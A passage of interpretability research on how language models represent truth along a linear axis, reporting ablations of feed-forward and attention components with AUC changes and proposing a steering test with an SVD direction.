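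Removing the perpendicular part $f_{\perp}$ gives better evidence that later layers use the feed-forward output. Removing it at the block where the feed-forward contribution starts to point against the axis lowered the later AUC by 0.021 to 0.033 in three of the six models. The perpendicular part can't change the score directly, so later layers must have turned some of it into a difference along the axis. In the other three models, removing it had no effect or raised the AUC slightly.

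Vicidomini also switched off whole components in the three blocks after the peak, refitting the axis each time. Switching off the feed-forward networks raised the AUC in all nine models in this comparison, by 0.053 to 0.211 according to his table, while switching off attention lowered it in eight of them. The feed-forward networks in these blocks therefore make truth harder to read along one direction, but the model may still need them to produce its answer.

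To test whether the model uses the SVD axis, one could repeat Marks and Tegmark's experiment with $v_1$ by adding it at the full stop of a false sentence, asking for a verdict and measuring the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". Repeating this with the mean difference and with a probability direction, at the same strength, would show whether $v_1$ has any effect that those directions don't.
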